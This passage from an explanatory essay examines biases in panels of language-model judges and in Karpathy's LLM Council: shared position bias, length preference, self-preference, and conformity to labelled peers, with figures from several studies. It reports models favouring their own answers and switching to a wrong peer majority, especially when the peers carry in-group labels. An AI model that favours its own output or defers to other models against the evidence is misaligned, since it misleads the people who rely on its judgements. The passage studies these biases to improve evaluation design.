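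Position bias can make judges agree even if they pay no attention to the answers. Suppose two judges each pick the second slot 90% of the time, regardless of what it contains. If both see the answers in the same order, they agree whenever both pick the second slot or both pick the first:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

If each judge sees the two answers in its own random order, either answer is equally likely to be in the second slot. Each judge then picks a given answer half the time, independently of the other judge, so the two agree on 50% of pairs. Five such judges are unanimous on 59% of pairs when they all see the same order, and on 6% when each gets its own.

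The false agreement also appears as correlated errors. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and both judges see the answers in the same random order. Both judges are then right on 81% of pairs when the better answer comes second and on 1% when it comes first, or 41% overall. Independent judges that are each right half the time would both be right on 25% of pairs, so the errors have a correlation of 0.64. Randomising the order separately for each judge reduces the correlation to zero, but each judge is still right only half the time.

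Real judges also respond to content, and their position biases differ in strength and direction, so shared bias will usually produce less agreement than this. Position bias cannot explain most of Kohli's correlations. The main test had no competing answers to swap, and when the three labels were listed in reverse, the panel was still worth almost the same, at 2.15 votes. However, in another test that used pairs of answers, all nine judges leaned towards answer A.

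A shared preference for length is harder to remove. Two judges that pick the longer answer 90% of the time also agree on 82% of pairs, whatever the order of the answers. A developer can expose the problem only by changing the length of the answers or correcting the scores for length.

### A council, stage by stage

In a council, the models that write the answers also judge them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple version called LLM Council in November 2025. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*, its default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The members answer a question and rank the answers. A chair, by default Gemini 3, then uses the answers and rankings to write the final reply.

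As in a simple vote, the members first answer independently, so they cannot conform to one another at this stage. They may still all agree with a false belief in the question, and their agreement may be wrongly treated as confirmation in the later stages. Judges from different developers make correlated errors, which suggests that varying the members offers only limited protection.

In the second stage, each member receives all the answers, including its own, under neutral labels such as Response A. It comments on each answer and ranks them from best to worst, and the program then averages each answer's ranks. Members can't conform to one another's rankings because they don't see them. However, every member gets the answers in the same order, so a shared position bias can make their rankings agree. Shuffling the answers separately for each member would prevent this without extra model calls.

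When Karpathy used the council to read book chapters, its members consistently praised GPT-5.1 most and ranked Claude last, according to his post announcing the program. He was not convinced, because he found GPT-5.1 a little too wordy and Claude too terse. This fits a preference for length, but it is one user's impression. GPT-5.1 also comes first in the default list of members, so its answer normally appears as Response A. The ranking could reflect length, position or better answers.

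In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 models write 100 dilemmas about personal relationships, answer them and judge one another's answers. For each dilemma, a judge compared a model's answer with one from Qwen1.5-32B, in both orders. Swapping the order changed about half of an average member's verdicts, but only a quarter of the majority verdicts. Much of the order effect must therefore have differed between members or been random, because a majority vote would not have removed a strong preference for one position that every member shared.

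Length had a clearer effect on the ranking. The prompt suggested a limit of 250 words, and the four lowest-ranked models all averaged fewer than 200. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 115 words, came last, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 228 and came fourth. Among models that wrote close to the limit, length had no significant effect. The judges may have been right to mark down very short advice on a painful personal problem, so the effect of length is not clear evidence of verbosity bias.

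### Self-preference and the names of peers

Council members may also favour their own answers. In the 20-model council, 12 members rated themselves higher than the council as a whole did. Excluding self-judgements hardly changed the ranking, because each model had only one of the 20 votes on its own answers. A member that moves its own answer from third place to first improves its average place by half a place in a council of four, but by only a tenth of a place in a council of 20. If all members favour themselves equally, the effects cancel, so self-preference mainly helps a model that favours itself more than the others do.

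Neutral labels do not fully prevent self-preference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews evidence that judges recognise and favour text they have written. Later work links this preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as who wrote it. A model could therefore favour another model's answer because its style is similar to the judge's own. If several council members learned from similar text, they would partly share this preference, and voting would not cancel it. However, Karpathy found that the members of his council surprisingly often ranked another model's answer above their own.

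Visible names also influence models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models faced seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The peers were either unlabelled or labelled as members of the model's own group or of another group. The groups were AI systems and humans, two model families, or an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green. The table shows how often models switched from the answer they had chosen alone to the peers' wrong one.

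| Grouping | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Without labels, the rate was 13.3%. It rose for peers from the same model family, but not statistically significantly, and fell significantly for peers from another family. The meaningless colour groups had the largest effect, so peers' likely competence does not fully explain the results.

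Lower conformity to outsiders is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that discounts outsiders when they are wrong may also discount them when they are right, as the trade-off between resistance and receptivity would suggest. In one result, a single peer from the other group gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, and conformity rose to 21.4%, higher than with no dissenter. This suggests that a correct objection can backfire when it comes from the other group.

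Asking the models to reason first removed most of these differences. Conformity fell to 6.7% without labels, 8.1% with peers from the same group and 5.6% with peers from the other group. For debates, Choi and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of removing the labels. They report that models deferred too much to their peers far more often than they held too firmly to their own answers. But a model could still follow an anonymous majority, because it can count the answers.

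### What reaches the chair

LLM Council hides the models' names while members rank the answers but shows them to the chair. The chair's prompt contains the question, each answer with the name of its model, and each member's full comments and ranking. The chair may therefore follow the majority, favour a familiar name or a long answer, or give more weight to one end of a long prompt. By default, the chair is also the same model as one of the council members, so it may read its own earlier answer under its own name.

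The closest experimental evidence on bias in a chair comes from the meta-judges that wrote their own verdicts. They were about as stable as single judges when the answers swapped places, and 2.3 points less stable when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred one answer. These results are reassuring, but they may not apply to a chair, which writes a new answer instead of choosing between two. LLM Council also gives its chair the answers and rankings in a fixed order, while the meta-judges read the other verdicts in shuffled order.

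These biases can reinforce one another. Suppose two answers are equally good, and that position, length and an apparent majority each add 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing one of them. Each bias alone would raise that answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62%. If all three favour the same answer, its chance rises to 82%. If length instead favours the other answer, the chance is 62% again. This calculation assumes that the effects add up, but they may not. For example, a judge that checks a suspiciously long answer more carefully might also be less likely to follow the majority.

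Ma and colleagues changed one feature of the prompt at a time, so their results cannot show whether the influences add together. Song, Kohli and Zhao and their colleagues also did not vary sycophancy, position and length together. All three could act at once in the 20-model council, but its designers limited the influence of position by showing each pair in both orders, and that of length by suggesting a common length.

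For nine of the models, Zhao and colleagues compared that council's ranking with one based on 1,343 ratings from 102 people and found a correlation of 0.92. A single member, DBRX, did equally well, so a council was not necessary to reproduce the human ranking. The council's main advantage was greater apparent certainty. When every member's vote was counted separately, the council distinguished 90.5% of pairs of models with confidence, compared with 50.5% for DBRX alone. When the votes were combined into one majority verdict per comparison, the figure was 73.7%, the same as for Mistral Large, the best single judge on this measure. If the members' errors were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, counting their votes separately makes the ranking look more certain than it is.
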